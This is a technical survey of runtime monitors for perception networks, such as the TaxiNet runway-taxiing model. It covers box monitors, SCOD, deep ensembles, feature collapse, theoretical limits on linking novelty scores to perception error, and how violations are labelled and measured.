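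Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 helped with classifiers, but TaxiNet's last layer is linear, so the length of the vector affects its output. If b is zero, doubling the features changes the estimate from 0.5 m to 1 m, yet both images get the same novelty score after scaling. A small k also needs care, because training video contains long runs of nearly identical frames, and all the neighbours may come from a single pass down the runway.

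A box monitor stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature over the training images of a class (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*). It raises an alarm if any feature of a new image falls outside its range. In the paper's small worked example, five training images of one class have the features (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. A new image at (0.03, 0.38) passes, although no training image has similar values in both features. An image at (0.10, 0.30) sets off an alarm.

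Henzinger and colleagues split each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster to reduce the empty space inside the boxes. For 512 features, a box takes only 1,024 numbers to store. The monitor never raises an alarm on an image used to build it, so every stray training image permanently enlarges a box. A basic box gives only a yes or no, but engineers can get an adjustable threshold by widening the ranges by a chosen margin.

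### SCOD and the weights that training leaves undetermined

Sharma and colleagues' SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) uses the network's weights to score novelty. A network has so many weights that its training images cannot determine them all, so some combinations of weights can change without noticeably altering the output on any training image. If the output for a new image depends on such a combination, the training data did not determine what that output should be.

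For example, suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and all 1,000 of its training inputs are (1, 0). The training data determine w₁, but any value of w₂ fits them equally well. The model's output for the input (0, 1) is w₂, so it is arbitrary.

SCOD applies this reasoning to a trained network in four steps.

1. For each training image xᵢ, it computes the matrix Jᵢ, which holds the rate of change of each output with respect to each weight. TaxiNet's matrix has two rows and 11.2 million columns.
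2. It averages over the n training images to obtain the Fisher matrix, F = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ. If someone changes the weights by a small vector d, the outputs on the training images change by dᵀFd in mean square. An eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which the training data hold the weights firmly. Along one with an eigenvalue near zero, the weights are free to move.
3. It estimates how uncertain the weights remain after training. If each weight has variance v beforehand, a standard Bayesian approximation gives a variance of v/(1 + 2nvλ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ.
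4. For a new image with matrix J(x), the score is the expected squared change in the outputs when the weights vary by these amounts:

score(x) = Σⱼ v ‖J(x)uⱼ‖² / (1 + 2nvλⱼ)

Here uⱼ is the j-th eigenvector of F and λⱼ is its eigenvalue. In the two-weight model, F has an eigenvalue of 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Sharma and colleagues use v = 1 throughout, which gives the input (1, 0) a score of 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, and the input (0, 1) a score of 1.

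These formulas apply to regression networks trained on squared error. For classifiers, the Fisher matrix has an extra factor that depends on the predicted probabilities.

No computer could handle TaxiNet's Fisher matrix directly. It has about 125 trillion entries, which would take up some 500 terabytes. Most of its eigenvalues are zero, however, because 30,000 images with two outputs each can constrain at most 60,000 directions. The remaining eigenvalues usually fall off quickly. SCOD therefore keeps only the k largest and treats every other direction as undetermined:

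score(x) ≈ v ( ‖J(x)‖² − Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + 1/(2nv)) · ‖J(x)uⱼ‖² ), summed over the k largest

When the retained eigenvalues are large, each fraction is close to 1, and the score is roughly the squared length of J(x) after removing its components along the k directions that the training data constrain most.

SCOD uses matrix sketching to find those directions without building F. It multiplies each image's contribution to F by random matrices that compress it, and adds the results in a single pass through the data. Because the compression is linear, the sum is a compressed version of F, and SCOD can recover the leading eigenvectors from it. The recommended sketch holds 6k + 4 numbers per weight. For TaxiNet, Sharma and colleagues used k = 7, so the sketch had 46 numbers per weight and would take about 2 gigabytes. Processing all 30,000 images took less than half an hour.

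With k = 7, SCOD uses only seven of a possible 60,000 directions. This approximation can overestimate the exact score but never underestimate it, which Sharma and colleagues consider appropriate for safety-critical uses. That advantage seems doubtful, because engineers would set the alarm threshold using the same inflated scores. The inflation matters only if it differs between familiar and novel images. On a smaller network, raising k improved detection, with diminishing returns. On TaxiNet, SCOD separated images with changed weather and light from familiar ones almost perfectly even with k = 7.

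SCOD is related to the Mahalanobis distance. The rate of change of an output with respect to the last layer's weights is the feature vector h(x). If SCOD examines only the last layer, keeps every direction and uses a very large v, its score for a network with two outputs reduces to (1 + D²(x))/n, where D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. SCOD can also include earlier layers.

### Deep ensembles

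Researchers usually compare such scores with a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The networks should agree on inputs for which the training data determined the answer, and may disagree on others. Gustafsson and colleagues note that this simple approach has been hard to outperform.

For regression, the score is the variance of the networks' estimates. If five networks estimate the cross-track error as 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 m, the mean is 0.5 m and the variance is 0.004 m². If the estimates are −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 m instead, the mean is still 0.5 m but the variance is 1 m². When each network also outputs its own variance, the total variance is the variance of the estimates plus the average of the output variances.

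Sharma and colleagues trained five networks for their comparison and added the variances of the two outputs. This sum depends on the units of the outputs. A typical disagreement of 0.5 m between the networks adds 0.25 and one of 3 degrees adds 9, but the same angle in radians adds only 0.003. Unless engineers rescale the outputs first, one of them may hardly affect the score.

Unlike distance between features, disagreement between networks logically implies error. If two networks' estimates differ by 3 m, at least one is wrong by 1.5 m or more. Agreement doesn't guarantee a small error, because five networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake, and the variance of their estimates is then zero however large the error.

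The other drawback of ensembles is the computation they require. Engineers who already have a trained network must train more to form an ensemble. In the taxiing comparison, an ensemble took 31 ms per image, SCOD took 18 ms, a version of SCOD restricted to the last layers took 7 ms, and the network alone took 2 ms.

### Feature collapse

A feature score can detect an unusual image only if the image produces unusual features. Feature collapse occurs when an unusual image produces ordinary features. Training rewards a network for extracting the aircraft's position and does little to make it preserve other information. If the network discards some property of the image, images that differ only in that property have the same features, and no score based on those features can distinguish them.

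Collapse is harmless if an image taken at dusk has the same features as a noon image from the same position, because the network gives the same accurate reading for both and no alarm is needed. But a long crack in the tarmac could produce the features of a centreline 1 m to the left, which is dangerous because the network would report a centreline that is not there and the monitor would raise no alarm. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a novel image may fall inside one of a box monitor's boxes, and they suggest running a different kind of detector in parallel.

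There is evidence that regression networks discard a lot of information. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found, across various datasets and architectures, that the last-layer features collapse towards a space with only as many dimensions as the network has outputs. The last layer's weights span the same space. For TaxiNet, this space would be a plane inside the 512-dimensional feature space. The collapse does not occur without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the idea to earlier layers, where a linear map should be enough to predict the correct answer from a collapsed layer's features.

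If TaxiNet's features had collapsed almost completely onto the plane that determines the network's reading, the Mahalanobis distance would have two parts. The first would depend on the features' position within the plane, so it would indicate only whether the reading was a common one. The second would measure how far the features lay from the plane. The last layer ignores that distance, so it has no effect on the reading, but it might still be a useful sign that something about the image is odd. The score would be extremely sensitive to it because the training features hardly vary in directions away from the plane.

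One remedy is to compute scores from earlier layers, where the network has discarded less information. Lee and colleagues found that these scores were often better than those from the last layer, and they combined several layers with learned weights. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that restricting SCOD to the later layers often improved it. They suspect that the first layers detect generic patterns that occur in almost any photograph. In one of their experiments, the last layer alone was best for detecting new classes from CIFAR-10 itself, but detecting house numbers worked better with a larger share of the network. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the kind of novelty, which engineers may not know in advance.

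### Do these scores still measure novelty?

Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that examine only the input data, which excludes all of these scores. Features and outputs depend on both the image and the network's interpretation of it, so an alarm could mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore classify the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour, box, energy and ensemble scores as out-of-model-scope monitors, which detect signs of error, and want engineers to judge them by the errors they catch.

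Guérin and colleagues, three of whom also co-authored the newer classification, took a different view in 2022. They described out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope as "evaluation settings and not monitoring approaches per se". The same detector, fitted to the same training images, can serve either purpose. Dario and colleagues accept that the methods often overlap.

An early experiment supports the idea that feature scores can reveal errors on ordinary inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) recorded which neurons in one layer were active for each correctly classified training image, then used a monitor to flag any image whose pattern had not been recorded. The test images were held-out handwritten digits, which are in-distribution by the usual convention. The network misclassified 1.19% of them. The monitor flagged 7.66% of the images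 and caught about 69% of the errors. Of the flagged images, 10.7% were misclassified, nine times the overall rate. When the monitor also accepted patterns that differed from a recorded one in up to two neurons, it flagged 0.6% of the images, and nearly a third of those were misclassified, but it caught only about 16% of the errors.

The formulas for these scores, however, depend on how the network processes an image and do not include the network's errors. Suppose an engineer adds 1 m to one of the constants in b, so that every cross-track estimate shifts by 1 m. Many frames that were within the error bound now violate it. But the features h(x) and the rates of change in J(x) stay the same, so the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and SCOD scores do not change, and a box monitor built before the shift gives the same outputs. Adding 1 m to the estimates of every network in an ensemble also leaves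 the ensemble's variance unchanged.

Guérin and colleagues' earlier position therefore seems better for scores fitted without regard to error. These scores measure how unusual an image is to a particular network, which is still a form of novelty. The term "out-of-model-scope monitors" describes what engineers want the scores to do, and whether they do it is an empirical question.

Some monitors are built using information about the network's errors. Dario and colleagues fitted their box monitor only to correct runway detections, following a finding by Guérin and colleagues that removing misclassified training images produces better monitors. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) draws separate boxes around the features of correctly and incorrectly classified images. For TaxiNet, "correct" would mean that the error was within the bound.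 But a well-trained network makes few errors on its training images. A traffic-sign classifier in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was right on 99.98% of its training images and 96.73% of its validation images. Engineers who want to fit a monitor to errors will probably need labelled frames that the network has not trained on.

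## What novelty can and cannot reveal about error in principle

None of the scores described so far includes the network's errors in its formula. Without some assumption about how images relate to true states, no score computed from the image, the network and the training data can distinguish a large error from a small one. If the network's estimate and the true state both change smoothly from image to image, distance from the training data sets an upper limit on the error, but that limit is often too loose to be useful.

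### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose engineers train a network f on n images labeled with their true states, then build a monitor that gives each image x a novelty score φ(x). The score can be any quantity computed from the image, the network and the training data, such as a reconstruction error, a Mahalanobis distance or the variance of an ensemble.

Now take a new image x* and two possible worlds, A and B. The functions Ω_A and Ω_B give the true state behind each image in the two worlds. They agree on every training image but differ on the new one:

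Ω_A(x*) = f(x*)

Ω_B(x*) = f(x*) + 3 m

The engineers would have collected the same training data in both worlds, so they would have the same network, monitor and score φ(x*). But the perception error is zero in world A and −3 m in world B. If the error bound is 1.3 m, the monitor would raise a false alarm in world A if it raised one, and would miss a violation in world B if it didn't. The monitor is therefore wrong in one of the two worlds, whatever the formula for φ.

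For example, a runway might have two painted lines 3 m apart, one old and one new, while no training image showed more than one line. The network follows the old line. In world A the old line still marks the centre, and in world B the airport has moved the centreline to the new one. A good novelty score would probably flag the image because two lines are unusual, but the alarm would be justified only in world B. The argument also applies to familiar-looking images, since x* only has to differ slightly from every training image.

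Assuming covariate shift does not help us tell whether the network is wrong on x*. Within each world, the relation between images and correct answers is the same in training and deployment, but the training data don't determine that relation at x*. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't help either, because the network that steers the aircraft may be the one that is right.

Engineers can escape the argument by measuring errors on images like x*, or by assuming something that rules out one of the worlds.

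### The best that any score can do

In practice, a score may still be statistically related to error. Let η(t) be the probability that a frame with score t is a violation. If the monitor raises an alarm at that score, the alarm is false with probability 1 − η(t). If it stays silent, it misses a violation with probability η(t). A monitor that uses only the score T therefore has

P(wrong decision) ≥ E[min(η(T), 1 − η(T))]

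where E is the average over frames. If a missed violation costs c times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest rule is to raise an alarm whenever η(t) exceeds 1/(1 + c). This rule need not be a threshold on the score, because η(t) need not rise with t.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the limit works.

| Score | Frames per 1,000 | Probability of violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
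| Low | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Medium | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| High | 10 | 40% | 4 |

If the monitor raises an alarm only on high scores, it catches 4 of the 22 violations and raises 6 false alarms. If it includes medium scores, it catches 13 violations and raises 87 false alarms. The other 9 violations are among the 900 low-scoring frames, and no further processing of the score can distinguish them from the rest. The rule with the fewest wrong decisions never raises an alarm, because a violation is less likely than not at every score. If a missed violation is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for η is about 5%, and the best rule raises an alarm on both medium and high scores.

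A monitor that uses the whole image can do better, because it can distinguish frames that have the same score. It still fails when two true states produce the same image. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) gives an example in which a simulated robot arm holds a rubber duck and a network estimates the duck's orientation from camera images. In one run the arm moved too close to the camera and the duck fell out of the frame. The image then contained no information about the duck's orientation, and the network's error rose sharply.

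If two positions 3 m apart produce the same image, the network reports the same position for both and is wrong by at least 1.5 m in one of them. A monitor that uses only the image must also raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. Whether a novelty score would raise one depends on the training images. An image without the duck is novel if the duck appeared in every training image. At TaxiNet's runway intersection, the markings were hidden, but the retrained network's training data included many such images, so their novelty scores would probably have been low.

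Telling apart states that look the same in an image takes information from outside it, perhaps from another sensor or an earlier frame. A robot can also move to get a better view. Chou and colleagues required a final orientation estimate accurate to 0.1 radians in each of three angles. Their planner moved the arm towards positions with smaller perception errors and met the requirement in all 100 trials, compared with 7 for an arm that stayed still.

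### A two-feature example

A small example shows how novelty and error can come apart inside a network. Suppose the network has two features, h₁ and h₂, with mean zero and identity covariance over the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary length of the feature vector. The true cross-track error is a weighted sum of the features, but the network has learned a weight for h₁ that is too large by 0.5 m, so its weight error is (0.5, 0). Its perception error in metres is

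e = 0.5 h₁

With an error bound of 1.3 m, a frame is a violation if h₁ is above 2.6 or below −2.6.

| Shift of the features from their mean | Novelty score | Added error | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 6 | 0 m | No |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 m | Yes |

The harmless frame has twice the score of the dangerous one. Any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous frame also flags the harmless one, and a threshold between 3 and 6 flags only the harmless one. A similar example exists for any invertible covariance matrix, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales it to the identity.

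The score is still informative in ordinary conditions. No frame with a score below 2.6 can be a violation. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.9% of frames are violations and 3.4% have scores above 2.6, so a threshold of 2.6 catches every violation and about 27% of its alarms are justified. Since all directions are equally likely, the probability of a violation at a score t above 2.6 is

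η(t) = (2/π) arccos(2.6/t)

which is 33% at a score of 3 and 71% at a score of 6.

These probabilities depend on the mix of conditions. Suppose evening light changes only h₂, and h₁ stays near zero. A score of 6 in the evening then means no violation, even though the network and the formula for the score are the same. Conformal methods, which use measured errors to set a threshold, have the same weakness if the measured frames come from different conditions.

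The signal gets weaker as the number of features grows. TaxiNet has 512 features. If they were Gaussian with identity covariance, a typical training frame would score about √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Frames with h₁ = 3, which are violations in the example, would score about 22.8 on average. The score would barely rise on these frames because the other 511 features, which don't affect the error in this example, make up nearly all of the distance.

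There is also a general bound for linear models like this one. If the true state is a linear function of the features, and the network's error averages zero over the training images, then

|e| ≤ D × e_rms

where D is the Mahalanobis distance and e_rms is the root-mean-square error on the training images. In the two-feature example e_rms is 0.5 m, so the bound at a distance of 3 is 1.5 m, and the frame at (3, 0) reaches it exactly. With 512 features and the same e_rms, the bound for a typical training frame is 11 m, too large to be of any use on a runway.

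### Error bounds from smoothness

Distance limits the error if neither the network's estimate nor the true state changes too fast, even if the true state is not a linear function of anything. A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′, so its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

Suppose the network f has constant L_f and the true-state map Ω has constant L_Ω. For a new image x and a training image xᵢ, the perception error e(x) = f(x) − Ω(x) satisfies

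e(x) = e(xᵢ) + [f(x) − f(xᵢ)] − [Ω(x) − Ω(xᵢ)]

so that

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(xᵢ)‖ + (L_f + L_Ω) ‖x − xᵢ‖

The error on the new image is therefore at most the error on the nearest training image plus a constant times the distance between the two. This rules out world B when x* is so close to a training image that the true state cannot have changed by 3 m between them. The distance to the nearest training image can also serve as a novelty score with a guaranteed bound on the error.

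The problem is the size of the constant. Suppose a camera takes greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and a sideways movement of 1 m changes the image by a distance of 5. Then L_Ω is at least 1/5 = 0.2 m per unit, and an accurate network needs an L_f of about the same size. Suppose also that L_Ω + L_f is 0.4 m per unit and the error on the nearest training image is 0.2 m. If every pixel becomes brighter by b, the distance between the images is 64b.

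| Increase in brightness b | Distance | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.46 m |
| 0.04 | 2.56 | 1.22 m |
| 0.10 | 6.40 | 2.76 m |
| 0.30 | 19.20 | 7.88 m |

With an error bound of 1.3 m, the guarantee is useful up to an increase in brightness of about 0.04. Beyond that, it no longer rules out a violation, even though the aircraft hasn't moved and the network may still process the brighter image correctly. This happens because the constant has to allow for the most dangerous change possible at each distance, and the formula applies it to every change, including harmless ones. These numbers are also optimistic, because they use the smallest value of L_Ω that the example allows. Engineers cannot find the true value by inspecting the network, because L_Ω is a property of the world.

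Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, get a tighter bound by measuring distance between true states instead of images. They assume that each state s produces exactly one image, so the perception error is a function e(s) of the state. They also assume that within a radius r of each training state s_d, the error changes by at most S per unit of distance from s_d. The bound is then

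‖e(s)‖ ≤ ‖e(s_d)‖ + S ‖s − s_d‖, whenever ‖s − s_d‖ ≤ r

This assumption is weaker than a Lipschitz condition because it compares each state only with a training state, not with every other nearby state.

Engineers can estimate S by sampling densely around each training state and taking the steepest change in error they observe. They then add a margin for steeper changes between the samples, and choosing that margin requires a further assumption about smoothness. Sampling at intervals of a tenth of the radius r takes about 100 points around each training state with two state variables and about a million with six. Dean and Recht also rely on dense sampling in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, where they prove a uniform error bound for kernel regression, which estimates the state behind a new image from similar training examples.

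The bound of Dean and colleagues is meant to help design a controller. It can't serve as a monitor because, like a perception contract, it takes the true state as its input. Suppose a perception error of 1 m can push a car at most *a* metres from the states in its training data, and each metre away adds at most *S* metres of error. Then error and distance can't keep increasing each other without limit as long as *aS* is less than 1. In a driving simulator, the errors of two perception systems grew with distance from the training data as the bound assumes. Controllers designed with a condition of this kind stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed.

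Chou and colleagues extend the bound to include known features of the environment, such as the positions of obstacles. They also take the minimum over all training points, because the nearest one may have an unusually large error:

‖e(z)‖ ≤ minᵢ ( ‖e(zᵢ)‖ + L_p ‖z − zᵢ‖ )

Here z combines the state and the environment, and L_p is the Lipschitz constant of the error.

The bound's usefulness depends on the task. For a simulated car with 250,000 training images, the estimated L_p was 0.024 and the estimated size of the gaps between training points was 0.69, in mixed units of metres and radians. The error can therefore grow by only about 0.017 across a gap. For the arm with the duck, L_p was 2.45. To guarantee an error below 0.1 radians, a training point would have to lie within 0.041 of the current state, even if the network made no error at that point. A regular grid that fine would need about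 91,000 points for the duck's three orientation angles alone, and the arm adds seven joint angles. The training set had 62,500 images. The bound therefore can't guarantee that accuracy everywhere, so the planner has to look for places where the bound is tight.

The bound also holds only inside a trusted region around the training data. When Chou and colleagues did not restrict their planner to this region, the car left the corridor computed for it in 90 of 150 trials. With the restriction, it never did. L_p is estimated from sampled data, and its stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The method also assumes training images without noise, because if two images of the same state gave different errors, the distance between the states would be zero and no finite L_p would satisfy the bound.

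Measuring distance between states tightens these bounds partly because it leaves out most of the changes that novelty scores are meant to detect. If each state produces only one image, the lighting cannot change while the state stays the same. Engineers could include lighting in the state z, but they would then need to know it during operation and sample it densely in training.

### Bounds on the rate of violations

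Some theory links novelty to error across many images at once. Sinha and colleagues point to classic results which connect a model's loss of performance in new conditions with how well a classifier can tell the new data from the old. A simple version applies to violations under covariate shift. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of images. The probability of a violation given the image is the same in both conditions, so

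new violation rate ≤ old violation rate + δ

The best possible classifier for distinguishing old images from new ones, tested on an equal mix of both, is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. Suppose the old violation rate is 0.3%. If the best classifier is right 60% of the time, δ is 0.2 and the new violation rate is at most 20.3%. If it is right 99% of the time, as even a simple classifier probably can be when distinguishing dusk from noon, δ is 0.98 and the limit is 98.3%, which is almost no limit.

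The bound is so weak because images that never occurred in the old conditions count in full towards δ, as if the network misread all of them. Nothing in the old data rules this out, which is the two-worlds argument again. The bound also applies only to the rate of violations, not to any particular frame.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Likelihood scores have a further problem even if the generative model is perfect, because the value of a probability density depends on the numbers used to describe the image. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) examines how much this dependence matters.

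Suppose a sensor measures light intensity as u, between 0 and 1, and the camera stores v = √u, much as many cameras do to represent dark tones more finely. u and v contain the same information, but by the change-of-variables formula, the density of v is the density of u multiplied by 2√u.

| Scene | u | Density of u | v | Density of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.04 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bright | 0.64 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

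The bright scene is more novel if the monitor uses u, and the dark scene is more novel if it uses v. The ranking depends on the camera's file format, although the scenes and the true states are the same. If the perception network first converts v back to u, its errors are also the same.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give images any densities that vary continuously from image to image and never fall below some positive minimum. The change only has to alter one coordinate. A designer could therefore produce nearly any ranking of images by density without losing information.

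The problem remains even when the overall distribution is held constant. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of a familiar and an unusual image without changing the overall distribution. They rotate a small region around the midpoint between the two images, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge. A normalizing flow could therefore turn its training images into a perfect standard Gaussian and still place a strange image near the centre.

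These results assume continuous inputs, a density above zero everywhere and a convex set of possible inputs. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method should give the same answer in any invertible coordinates. A ratio of two densities does, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, but it requires the same guess about novel images as the likelihood corrections. The Lipschitz bound is also less vulnerable to a change of coordinates. If the change alters distances, it also alters the Lipschitz constant, so the bound may become looser or tighter but remains true.

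### No score detects every kind of novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that a single-image score cannot even detect all novelty. As long as different images can have the same score, there are novel distributions on which the score does no better than chance. They construct one by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing which images occur at each score.

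In the two-feature example, rotating each Gaussian training frame's feature vector onto the h₁ axis, without changing its length, leaves every frame's score unchanged. The score distribution and the monitor's alarm rate therefore stay the same. But the share of violations rises from 0.9% to 3.4%, because each frame's whole deviation now lies in the direction that causes error. Rotating the vectors onto the h₂ axis instead would remove every violation, again without changing the scores.

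Zhang and colleagues also attribute the likelihood paradox to errors in the models, and they show that a very small error is enough to cause it. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each novel image zero. A slightly worse model divides 1% of the total probability equally among the novel images, so each novel image has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each familiar one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. This model ranks every novel image as more likely than every familiar one, yet only 1% of the images it generates are novel. The average log-likelihood of the familiar images, which is the usual measure of a generative model's quality, falls by just 0.01.

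If familiar and novel images can overlap, no detector is perfect, and a better density model may even be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues showed the latter by treating a trained flow as the true distribution and roughly fitting a second flow to samples from it. The second flow separated those samples from celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

The disagreement with Le Lan and Dinh is therefore mainly about overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that an image with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether two image distributions are separate. Separation seems plausible for house numbers and animals, but much less so for runway images taken by day and at dusk, because daylight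 fades gradually and a training set may well contain a few dim images.

### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) asks when an algorithm can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory. The algorithm receives n labelled images from known classes, then must sort new images into those classes or reject them as belonging to none. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected loss approaches the best achievable loss as n grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of familiar and novel distributions.

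In ordinary supervised learning, theorists can often prove such results without restricting the distributions. Fang and colleagues show that this is impossible for detection, which isn't learnable if familiar and novel images may overlap freely. If two worlds have the same familiar images but different novel ones, the algorithm learns the same rule in both, even though the best rule may differ where familiar and novel images overlap.

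Even when the distributions are separate, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so a guarantee about what happens as n grows without limit is of little practical use.

In theory, detection is more promising when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. But under covariate shift on a runway, the content stays the same and the style may change only gradually. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

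The position paper *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* argues specifically against scores based on a classifier's features or uncertainty. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. According to the paper, this problem has no simple fix, because the network was never trained to recognise when an image shows neither animal.

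Both works concern images from unknown classes, and Fang and colleagues' loss function counts every rejection of a novel image as correct. For a monitor of perception error, rejecting a novel image is not correct if the network perceived it accurately, and the monitor must also catch errors on familiar images. The theory does not show that a monitor can learn to detect violations, even where novelty detection is learnable.

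## Defining a violation and measuring how well a monitor catches it

No theory guarantees that a novelty score tracks perception error, so engineers have to test each monitor on frames whose errors they know. The result depends on how they label the frames and which measure they report.

### Labelling a frame

During a test, engineers record each image with a reference state, which stands in for the true state. A simulator supplies this state exactly. On a real vehicle, it has to come from a much more accurate sensor, such as survey-grade satellite positioning, or from people who label the images later. The engineers use the reference state to compute the perception error, then check the error against the bound. If the bound is 1 m cross-track and 3 degrees in heading, a frame with errors of 0.2 m and 3.5 degrees is a violation because its heading error exceeds the bound.

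An imperfect reference sensor can produce wrong labels. Suppose a network's cross-track errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the bound is 1 m. The true share of violations is 1.24%. If the reference sensor has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the measured share rises to 1.53%, nearly a quarter more. A delay between the camera and the reference sensor also distorts the measured error. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s at an angle of 10 degrees to the centreline moves sideways at 0.87 m/s, so a delay of 0.1 seconds adds about 9 cm.

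### Moving the bound

The choice of bound can decide which monitor looks better. Here are six invented frames with scores from two monitors.

| Perception error | Score from monitor A | Score from monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 m | 2 | 5 |
| 0.7 m | 3 | 2 |
| 1.2 m | 5 | 4 |
| 1.6 m | 6 | 1 |
| 2.5 m | 4 | 6 |

With a bound of 1 m, the last three frames are violations. Pairing each of them with each of the three harmless frames gives nine pairs. Monitor A gives the violation the higher score in all nine, so its AUROC is 1. Monitor B does so in five, so its AUROC is 0.56. With a bound of 2 m, only the last frame is a violation. Monitor A scores it above three of the other five frames, for an AUROC of 0.6, and monitor B scores it above all five, for an AUROC of 1.

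This could happen in practice if monitor A responded to dim light, which causes moderate errors, and monitor B to a blocked camera, which causes large ones. An AUROC for violations therefore means little unless the bound is stated. If a safety proof assumes a particular bound, the monitor should be tested at that bound.

### Labels for object detection

Some networks draw boxes around objects instead of estimating a position. To label their output, engineers compare each predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual rule, which counts a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the predicted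 box is spurious, and any true box without a match is missed. A badly placed box can therefore count as two mistakes, one spurious box and one missed object.

The IoU threshold serves as the error bound. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, its IoU is (1 − d)/(1 + d). A shift of 20% gives 0.67, which passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails a threshold of 0.7. Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 for runway detection because landing requires accurate localisation. A fixed threshold is also stricter for distant objects. A shift of 5 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.60 for a box 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.95 for one 200 pixels wide, although the error in the object's direction is about the same.

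A monitor that accepts or rejects whole images needs one label per image. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it has any spurious or missed box. Other measures apply to individual boxes, such as the minimum uncertainty error, which Feng and colleagues describe as the lowest probability of a mistake when using a threshold on the network's uncertainty to separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because it covers only the boxes that the network drew, a monitor's score doesn't get worse when it fails to flag a missed pedestrian.

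### Novelty labels and error labels

Many experiments label frames by novelty instead of error, treating the original test images as negatives and altered or foreign images as positives. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the two approaches can use the same images and measures and differ only in their labels.

Switching from novelty labels to error labels can change a monitor's AUROC substantially. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames from noon and 1,000 from dusk, and a monitor raises an alarm on exactly the dusk frames. With novelty labels, its AUROC is 1. Suppose also that the network violates the error bound on 20 noon frames and 50 dusk frames. With error labels, the monitor catches 50 of the 70 violations but raises 950 false alarms, and its AUROC falls to 0.61.

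Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that using novelty labels assumes the network can be trusted on familiar data but not on novel data. These labels are suitable for testing whether a monitor detects a novel condition such as dusk, but not for testing whether it predicts the network's errors.

### Frames, episodes and first violations

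Violations tend to come in episodes that last many frames. If engineers label every frame, long episodes dominate the result. Suppose a test drive has one episode of 300 frames and ten episodes of 10 frames each. A monitor that detects only the long episode catches 75% of the violating frames but just one episode in eleven.

With per-frame labels, a monitor also gets credit for late alarms. If an episode lasts three seconds and the alarm starts after one second, the monitor catches two thirds of the frames but gives no warning before the estimate goes wrong.

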